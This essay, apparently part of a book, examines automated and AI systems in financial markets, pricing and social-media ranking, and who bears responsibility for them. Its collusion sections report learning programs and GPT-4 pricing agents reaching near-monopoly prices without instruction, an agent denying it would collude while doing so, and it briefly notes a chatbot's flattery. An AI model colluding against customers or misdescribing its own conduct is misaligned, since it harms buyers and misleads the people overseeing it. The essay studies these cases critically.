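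In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and five co-authors examined the most extreme brief price moves on Nasdaq and found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused them. When a single share was moving, these traders on average bought while others were selling heavily and sold while others were buying. But when several shares had extreme moves at the same time, they took more liquidity from the market than they supplied.

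This fits with what Kirilenko and colleagues found in the E-Mini, since nearly everything fell at once on May 6. A firm that absorbs a sudden sale in one share can offset its risk in others, but not when most shares are falling together. A regulator can therefore learn little about the next general jump from a long record of good behaviour in ordinary ones.

### Pausing a whole market

The exchange stopped the E-Mini's fall, which no trading firm could have done. Participants don't control the market, but its operator can at least limit and stop trading there, so the intermediate version of the argument needs to be qualified.

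Suppose the exchange in the stop-loss example halts trading after the third sale, when the price is 95.4 and the order at 96 has been triggered but not filled. If enough buyers arrive during the halt that each further sale lowers the price by only 0.5, the order at 96 takes the price to 94.9. This triggers the order at 95, which takes the price to 94.4, and the cascade ends there instead of at 87. If no buyers arrive, the price still falls to 87 after trading resumes.

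Buyers arrived after the pause in May 2010, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, in which orders collect and then trade together so that nobody gains by being first. But this was one event, with no comparison case. Prices had already fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters, some of whom might have come within the next few seconds without the pause.

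Circuit breakers have since had mixed results. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares. On August 24, 2015, a day of heavy selling, these pauses halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange). A fund's price is supposed to follow the shares it holds, and traders struggled to value funds when many of those shares were not trading. Some funds fell much further than their holdings did.

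China's experiment with circuit breakers went worse. In January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a rule that paused all trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who see a halt approaching sell early to avoid being trapped. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and three co-authors, derives such an effect in a mathematical model, where the price becomes more volatile as it nears the threshold and is more likely to reach it than it would be without the rule. Chinese shares were falling for other reasons too, so the two closures alone don't prove that the rule made the falls worse.

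Differences in design may explain the different results. The Chicago pause lasted five seconds, hardly long enough for traders to fear being unable to get out of their positions. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so when trading resumed after a 5% fall, traders had reason to sell before a further drop closed the market for the day. Designers of circuit breakers need a fair idea of how traders will respond to the breaker itself, though they need not understand every trading program.

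### AI agents as traders

Nearly all the programs in these episodes followed rules that people had written. Financial firms are now adopting AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of how British firms use them. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy". Some firms were in more than one of these groups. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports 105 full responses and cautions that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole industry.

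Trading is probably behind the average in its use of autonomous AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She cited no market disturbance that agents had caused. She was concerned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify a market fall.

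When a bank has many loan officers, their independent errors partly cancel, a benefit that is lost when agents respond alike. If 100 funds each buy or sell 1,000 contracts, with equal chances of either, the typical imbalance is about 10,000 contracts when they decide independently and 100,000 when they all follow one model. Human fund managers also follow one another, so the agents' correlation should be compared with theirs, but nobody yet knows how correlated the agents are. Reliance on outside vendors may increase that correlation. In the same survey, vendors provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important.

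The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, repeated the warning in November. It noted that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if each agent did exactly what its owner intended. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point about bank runs that month. The paradox of prudent safeguards applies to households as well as trading firms. An agent that moves a customer's savings out of a bank at the first bad rumour protects that customer, but if a million agents do so in the same minute, they may bring down a bank that would have survived the rumour.

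Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He also warned of collusion, which raises separate questions about what programs learn from one another's prices. He compared agents to employees and fund managers, who may also pursue goals other than their clients', and he stressed governance and accountability under the existing rules rather than asking for new ones.

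In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that that comparison is incomplete, because a client and a fund manager who know different things can at least describe them to each other, whereas people may have no concepts that express an AI agent's decision rule. The agent, meanwhile, can learn how people think. He would therefore keep separate markets where people could keep trading without agents.

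The Flash Crash partly supports this worry. Investigators could reconstruct it largely because the fund's rule fitted in a sentence and staff at other firms could explain why their systems had paused. With learned agents, interviewing staff might reveal very little. But investigators could run a saved copy of an agent on the day's data with and without the large sale, which they could never do with a human trader. They would need copies from most of the important firms, since each agent's actions would change the prices the others saw.

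For now, central banks are using simulations to try to learn about AI agents before a crisis. In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and said it was testing for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Its Project Logos, run with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, has AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market to find out which design features make them herd.

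Such an experiment can vary one feature at a time, which no one could do with the events of May 2010. If agents sell together only when they are built on the same model, that is good evidence that a shared model can cause herding. It does not show how often herding would occur in a real market, where agents would face human investors, legal limits, and trading halts that a designer may have left out. Agents trained on financial history may also recognise an imitation of a famous crash and act on what they learned about how it ended.

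Breeden suggested that the simulations could also test remedies, such as a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Only exchanges and regulators could operate it, and they would have to agree in advance on what should trigger it. China's experience suggests that any public threshold poses a problem, because agents trained to avoid losses might well learn where it lies and sell just before the price reaches it.

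## Pricing and ranking systems that learn from results

Companies usually collude by agreeing to keep their prices high, and regulators enforcing competition law mostly look for that agreement. Economists have asked whether pricing programs could learn to set the same high prices by trial and error, without an agreement or an instruction to cooperate. If so, a firm could belong to something like a cartel without knowing it. The two booksellers on Amazon chose their own multipliers, but a firm whose software learns from results chooses only the goal, usually profit, and may not know how the software has learned to reach it.

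### How a program learns to set prices

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one row for each situation it may meet, such as "I charged 1.70 last time and my competitor charged 1.62", and one column for each price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates only the cell it has just used:

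new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next row)

Here α is the weight on the newest result, and δ is the value of a profit next period relative to the same profit today. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the cell holds 5.00, the latest profit is 0.30, and the highest value in the next row is 5.20. The bracket comes to 5.24, so the cell rises to about 5.04.

Usually the program charges whichever price has the highest value in the current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, because it can't learn about prices it never charges. It does this less often over time. Nothing in the method refers to cooperation, and the competitor's price is used only as part of the label on a row.

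In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two of these programs in a simulated market. The programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Each chose among 15 prices, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

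The programs ended up charging well above the competitive price. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, they captured 70% to 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. In the main experiment they captured 85%, which made their profits about 44% higher than under competition. The share captured fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Early experiments with human sellers rarely found collusion among more than two, though some later ones did.

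High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers stopped the learning, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the competitor typically dropped its price to about 1.54. In most cases, prices returned to their starting level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the program's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3 or 4%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, stayed close to the competitive price. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to collude by punishing price cuts, although nobody had told them to and they could communicate only through prices.

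### Whether it would work outside a simulation

In one typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a study of faster learning methods, calculates that this would take more than three years if a seller changed its price 30 times an hour, the most Amazon's interface allowed. A real seller's costs, products and competitors would change long before then.

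*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) raises other objections besides slowness. For collusive prices to emerge, both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and the same list of prices, and must start at the same moment. Yet a firm would have little reason to stick with the algorithm, because the first simple alternative tested in the paper outperformed it. The version published in June 2026 concludes that this much synchronisation would itself seem to require a cartel agreement. It finds no reason yet for competition agencies to be overly suspicious of pricing software, except where firms use it to carry out an agreement or write it with collusion in mind. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is also no evidence that real sellers use Q-learning much.

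Calvano and his co-authors had anticipated part of this. Prices began to rise long before the learning finished, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But such training may not carry over to a new competitor. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with programs they had not trained with, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. At 30 price changes an hour, 40,000 periods take about eight weeks. That is a long time to sell at poor prices, but not absurdly long for a firm that expects to face the same competitor for years.

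### What the table has learned

Whether the programs really punish price cuts is now in doubt. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same simulated market and got the same high prices, on average two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also confirmed that a forced one-period price cut usually loses money, as it did in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the competitor cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as if it had been undercut.

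A cartel could in principle punish every departure from its agreed price, but no documented human cartel has punished members for charging more. The paper proposes a more ordinary explanation for the pattern. With the learning switched off, the two tables together determine which situation follows each of the 225. In 914 pairs, all 225 led back to the usual prices, so prices would have returned after any disturbance.

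Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same thing in 92% of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to resume cooperation after a price war. They also pointed out that after a small forced cut both programs cut further before recovering, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point. Both readings fit this evidence about equally well, so the new study's profit calculation is more useful for deciding between them. Given the competitor's table, the best possible plan would have earned a program 17.5% more on average than it was earning. If punishment were keeping prices up, cheating shouldn't be so profitable. The programs missed these plans because they had nearly stopped experimenting by the time prices settled. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a compatible result, that under certain conditions Q-learning programs hold high prices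 without any punishment.

Here the observers had every number in both tables and could replay any situation as often as they liked. They could predict the next price by reading one row, yet competent economists disagreed for six years about what the programs had learned. A firm would know less, because it would have only its own table. But the disagreement is about why prices are high, and a firm can tell whether they are high from its prices and costs alone. It could also run the same tests before launch, since they work on any program that has stopped learning.

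### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have to report their prices to a public database, but not how they set them. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software. They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these shifted within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About a fifth of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in 2017, when the software became widely available.

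Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't. A better manager, for instance, may be raising profits anyway. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's stations had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often encourages or subsidises new technology. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, puts the resulting increase in margins at roughly 15%. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. These are percentages of the margin, not the pump price, so for a station that makes 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase is about 3 cents.

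The comparison with lone stations is the best evidence. If the software had only forecast demand better, it should have helped local monopolists too, so the gain probably came from weaker competition. Clark and Ershov add that stations in fully automated markets became more likely to cut prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

That could be a learned punishment, or it could be a simple price-matching rule written by a programmer. The effect on competition would be much the same, because a station that is matched within minutes wins few customers by undercutting. The data don't show which it was, or whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. If headquarters introduced other changes along with the software, the estimate includes their effects too. The study reports no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.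 It is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices in a real market, but rather weak evidence that the software learned to collude there.

### Sellers that use language models

A language model can reach prices above the competitive level without 850,000 periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. In each period, each copy read recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself, then set a new price. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. Within 300 periods, which would take ten hours at Amazon's maximum rate, both copies were charging well above the competitive price.

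Small differences in wording had large effects. In one version of the instructions, the agent was told not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In another, it was told that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. The researchers then told agents that early profits are better than late ones, which should make collusion harder because an impatient seller has less to fear from future retaliation. Prices hardly changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. A merchant could easily have written any of these instructions without foreseeing the result.

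Unlike a Q-table, the agents' notes contain readable reasons, but a model's account of itself can be wrong. Fish and colleagues tested the notes by rewinding the simulation and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The notes therefore influence the price, and worry about price wars is part of the explanation, though perhaps a small part, since only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars.

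In February 2026, after two years of progress in language models, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, still far above the competitive price of 1.47.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that studies of this kind usually pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other, whereas real firms use different models, private instructions and different information. Fish and colleagues did test one mixture, giving each seller a different version of the instructions. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent that had been told about undercutting earned more than its competitor. A firm that experimented with its instructions might therefore drift towards tougher competition, which would benefit customers. The market in their study is also very simple, with two sellers and costs that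 never change.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would collude, it said it would not, and a careful merchant who asked beforehand might get the same answer. Running a few hundred simulated periods would be a better test and would cost little. But a merchant who found high prices that way would also find high profits, and might not look much further.

### Traders that learn to hold back

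Slow learning matters less in financial markets, where millions of interactions can take place in days. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies simulated traders with private information about what an asset is worth. Each trader can profit by buying heavily when the asset is cheap, but heavy buying pushes the price up and reduces everyone's profit. Traders that used Q-learning learned to trade less heavily, and earned more than they would have under competition.

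This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, the price revealed when a program had traded too aggressively, and the programs learned to retaliate. When random trading was heavy, the price no longer revealed this, but the programs still held back because of a bias in how they learned.

Suppose a bold trade has an equal chance of gaining 12 or losing 8, so it earns 2 on average. If a program happens to win at first, it keeps making the trade, and its estimate of the trade's value becomes accurate. If it loses at first, it lowers its estimate and stops making the trade, so it gets no further results to correct the error. Learning this way therefore corrects estimates that are too high but can leave low ones in place. If every firm's program learns this way, all the programs become too cautious, and all the firms profit as a result.

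This resembles what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in the pricing programs. It poses a problem for a regulator, who would look for a threat and find only a shared mistake. A firm could correct its own program by making it experiment more, but this would cost money and lower the firm's profits.

### Facebook's change of 2018

Social networks also use systems that learn from results, in this case users' reactions rather than profits. The software predicts how likely a user is to like, share or comment on each post it might show. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed.

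In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful" interaction between people, especially friends and family, over passive reading and watching. The Wall Street Journal later obtained internal documents showing that the ranking system counted a like as 1 point, a plain reshare as 5 and a substantial comment as 30.

Suppose (the probabilities are invented) that a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a substantial comment. A like is worth 1 point and a substantial comment 30, so the photo scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. An attack on a politician has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a substantial comment, so it scores 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 and is shown first. The formula doesn't reward anger itself, but the software has correctly learned which posts people argue under.

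Facebook's researchers found that something like this was happening. According to the Journal's report in September 2021, they wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on political content and news, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's staff estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

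No test on old data would have found that, because the parties were reacting to the weights. Past prices would likewise not have exposed the booksellers' loop. Facebook could change the weights, but it didn't employ the people who wrote the posts.

Frances Haugen, a former employee, supplied the documents and had selected them to make a case against Facebook, which replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Still, the researchers had no obvious motive to exaggerate the harm their employer's product did. They describe a firm that chose a reasonable-sounding goal, got a different result, and found out fairly soon.

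Facebook was slower to act. The Washington Post reported that from 2017 the company had given an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like, and that its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew such reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company reduced the weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and used Facebook as much as before. In the spring of 2020 the company also stopped ranking political and health posts higher because it expected users to reshare them. An internal memo recorded that Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce meaningful interaction.

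### Twitter's experiment on politics

When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of users on the old chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, used this control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts to measure how much ranking amplified politicians' posts in seven countries. If a party's posts reach 1% of users in the control group and 2% of users with ranked feeds, the amplification is 100%.

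In six of the seven countries, all except Germany, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The gap was especially wide in Canada, where the ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%.

Because Twitter assigned the groups at random, the ranking must have caused the difference in reach between them. The experiment does not show which part of the ranking was responsible, or why. Right-wing politicians may have written posts that drew more replies, from admirers or furious opponents, or their supporters may have been more active. When Twitter's staff released the study, they said they knew what was happening but not why. The comparison also understates the ranking's influence on what people see, because some of what the control group saw had become popular in other people's ranked feeds.

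Twitter thus understood its system in that it had measured one of its effects very precisely, but it could not explain that effect. It could have removed the effect by switching the ranking off, as it had already done for 2 million people, but that would have been a crude remedy. To reduce the effect while keeping the rest of the ranking, Twitter would have needed some idea of the cause.

### Auerbach's meganets

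David Auerbach, a writer and former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, thinks cases like these have a common structure. His book *Meganets* (2023) defines a meganet as a persistent, evolving and opaque network of data and people that heavily influences how we see the world. His examples include Facebook, cryptocurrencies, large online games and India's national identity system. Hundreds of millions of people act on what the software shows them, and the software adjusts to what they do. This happens so fast and on such a scale that the owner is always reacting to something that has already changed. On this view, Zuckerberg doesn't control Facebook in any strong sense, and replacing him would not help much.

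The Polish party fits the thesis very well, and so does a fault that The Verge reported in 2022. Facebook's engineers noticed in October 2021 that the feed was showing more posts that its fact-checkers had marked as false, instead of demoting them. Views of such posts rose by as much as 30%, though Meta said the increases were small and temporary. For about five months, the engineers knew this safeguard was failing but could not find the cause. They watched the surge fade and return several times before they fixed the bug in March. It had been in the software since 2019.

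One objection is that the definition is too broad. A stock exchange, a city and the English language are all persistent, evolving and opaque to any one person, yet we don't usually conclude that a mayor has no control over a city. Auerbach would probably answer that speed and scale make the difference, but he would then need a measure of how much speed is too much, and Perrow's critics have shown that such a measure is hard to supply.

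The other, more damaging objection is that platforms have often changed outcomes on purpose, and quickly. The New York Times reported that after the American election of November 2020, Facebook gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers, and mainstream outlets became more prominent in the feed within days. Facebook later undid the change. Haugen told the US Senate in 2021 that the company's leaders knew how to make its products safer and would not do it. The history of the "angry" reaction supports this, since changing one number had roughly the effect the researchers had predicted.

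Twitter may provide a blunter example. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had altered the code to boost posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner. Musk denied it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares what users saw in ranked and chronological feeds during the same period, and finds that the ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. The measure counts extra appearances, so it is higher for people who post a lot and have many followers, and it can't prove that anyone changed the code. But if Platformer was right, one determined owner got the ranking on a very large network changed the way he wanted within days.

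The platforms had only coarse control in these cases. Facebook could make mainstream news more prominent for everyone, but it couldn't decide which article people would argue about or how a party would rewrite its posts in response. Auerbach's claim that companies lack control is well supported for such details but overstated for the network as a whole. He seems to accept this in his own proposals. He recommends blunt measures, such as slowing the spread of all posts and adding some randomness, because he thinks companies will never succeed in judging posts one at a time. Only a network's owner could carry out these measures, and they would work only if the owner still controls how fast the network runs.

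## Whether a firm that lacks control is still responsible

Responsibility includes more than blame, so a firm may be responsible for what its networks do even if Auerbach is right that companies cannot control them in detail. Blaming the firm may seem unfair in that case, but it may still owe compensation to the people it has harmed, or an explanation to the public, even when it has done nothing wrong. An employer, for example, commonly has to pay for damage that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if it chose and trained the employee well.

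### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible. The argument runs:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
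3. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

Ordinary machines cause no such difficulty, because the manual divides responsibility between maker and user. It describes how the machine will behave, and whoever uses the machine as described takes over control of it. For a candle, common knowledge of how candles behave serves as the manual. The person who lit the candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

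Matthias contrasts this with an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the best average waiting time, but could not have predicted this wait, because the system has changed its own settings since delivery. Better engineering would not eliminate such errors, since the system learns by trying things that may fail.

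Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines that keep learning while in use, which he thought unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they do. His argument does not cover systems such as Knight Capital's router, which followed rules that people had written, or the models that many lenders freeze before use.

### Knowing the rate but not the case

Premise 1 does not specify how much someone has to know. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that checks biopsies for lung cancer when no senior pathologist is available. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of healthy patients. Out of 10,000 healthy patients, it will flag about 200, and very probably between 170 and 230. The hospital therefore knows roughly how many healthy patients will be flagged, even though it cannot say which ones.

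Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote because a statistic can't rule out a particular error. That seems too strict. A driver who speeds past a school every day doesn't know whether he will hit a child, or which one, but we still blame him for taking the risk. The hospital likewise chose a program with a known error rate, and it decides whether to warn patients and offer them a second test. If it does all this well, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the remaining errors. Even then, the hospital had some control over the risk and accepted it for good reasons.

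Premise 2 does not distinguish between directing a system's behavior and limiting it. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery, and then runs into a child. Its maker might not have foreseen the galloping, but could still have capped the robot's speed. Similarly, the elevator's maker could have added a fixed rule that sends the nearest car to anyone who has waited five minutes, and let the system learn freely within that rule.

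Some harm will remain that nobody could reasonably have prevented, but this is also true of machines that don't learn. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take so long to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance, as it does with other accidents. Cases are harder when the loss falls on an outsider, as when a lender's mistake harms an applicant, than when NASA loses its own rover.

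That is a reason to require firms to pay compensation even when they are not at fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he gives this option little attention. The drawback is that a firm that must pay for harm it could not have prevented may withdraw a service that helps most of its customers.

### The choice to deploy

A common reply to Matthias is that someone who lacks control can still be responsible because of an earlier decision. A man who drinks until he can't steer is responsible for crashing because he could have stopped drinking or left the car at home. Similarly, a firm that cannot control its system could have decided not to deploy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control relies on a similar idea.

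Matthias answers that we cannot do without these machines, because tasks such as automated diagnosis and traffic control are too complicated for fixed programs. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an elevator without advertising its dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. This argument is plausible for a rural hospital that could not otherwise offer a diagnosis. It is much weaker for a retailer that could set prices by hand, or a lender whose complex model earns slightly more than a simple formula would. Even if society needs learning systems, it may not need the one that a particular firm chose to deploy.

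Responsibility can be traced back to a firm's earlier choice only if the firm could foresee something about the risk when it made that choice. Someone who drinks before driving knows that drunk drivers cause crashes. The mutual fund company in the Flash Crash could foresee that a large sale would push prices down, but not how other firms' programs would react. A responsibility gap is probably most plausible in cases like this, where many firms each contribute a little to the harm and most of them behave reasonably. Such a gap doesn't depend on whether the programs learn. Exchanges and regulators may still bear some responsibility, because they can change the rules for everyone.

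Kroll thinks firms can foresee more than they admit, and he calls it malpractice to deploy technology one cannot vouch for. He points out that the spread of fake news on social media may have been much more obvious in advance to journalism scholars than to programmers, so a firm that failed to anticipate it may have asked the wrong people. In his view, calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes" for its failures. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, yet we punish those whose work falls below the accepted standard of care. Environmental law similarly requires some polluters to use the best available technology.

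The comparison with medicine supports Matthias's argument as well as Kroll's. A doctor who meets the standard of care has not committed malpractice even if the patient dies. Likewise, a firm that did everything a careful firm would do could cause harm without being at fault. Medicine also has long-settled standards that other doctors can testify about. Kroll's argument applies easily to Knight because the firm already used automatic shutdowns elsewhere. It is less clear what standard would have required OpenAI to test its chatbot for flattery in April 2025, although its staff had discussed the risk.

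### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame a human operator who had little control over it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point they were making opposite inputs, one pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water less than four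 and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

The official French report blamed a combination of factors, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback they got from the aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have been watching. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its specification, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

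Elish also applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman correctly, and Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

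The driver bore some blame, since police found that she had been streaming a television show. Elish accepts that operators in her cases made real mistakes, but she argues that attention to those mistakes hides the people who designed the job. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common such misplaced blame is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the press took notice.

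Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, and the two can differ. Regulators fined Knight and Citigroup, not the technician who missed a server or the trader who typed in the wrong box.

### Judging the controls instead of the mechanism

A court or regulator can often hold a firm responsible without deciding whether anyone understood its system. For example, the American market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have risk controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. Among other things, these must block orders that exceed preset limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

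The SEC's case against Knight was its first under this rule. The SEC had to prove only that the firm's controls were inadequate, not that anyone there foresaw what the old code would do. Controls can be "reasonably designed" without being infallible, so a broker can comply and still have an accident. The rule also applies to each broker separately, and would do little about a cascade in which every broker stayed within its limits.

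*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) applied an equally ordinary standard to a chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page said that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt's claim.

Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal reached this decision without needing to know how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada had not explained.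 A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply to almost any firm that lets software answer its customers.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Some legal rules do depend on what someone knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that two firms' programs had arranged without human involvement. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords without updating the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. That program lost its outside price data and stopped working. B2C2's trading program then used a price its programmer had set for such situations, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software automatically sold other customers' bitcoin at that price to cover their debts, and Quoine reversed the trades the next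 day.

B2C2 sued Quoine, which replied that the trades rested on an obvious mistake. The law can release a party from a contract if the other side knew of such a mistake. But the programs that made the trades don't know anything in the relevant sense, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted, and it chose the programmer's. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the majority reasoned that such programs generally do only what their programmer made them do.

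According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had tried to take advantage of that. The court considered what he knew at any time from writing the program until the contract was formed, while the trial judge had considered only what he knew when he wrote it.

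B2C2's programmer had no such knowledge, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. One of the five judges dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised that something had gone badly wrong. According to Asia Law Network, it was up to Quoine to set limits and refuse trades at unprecedented rates. Much like Knight, Quoine bore the loss because it had no limit in place.

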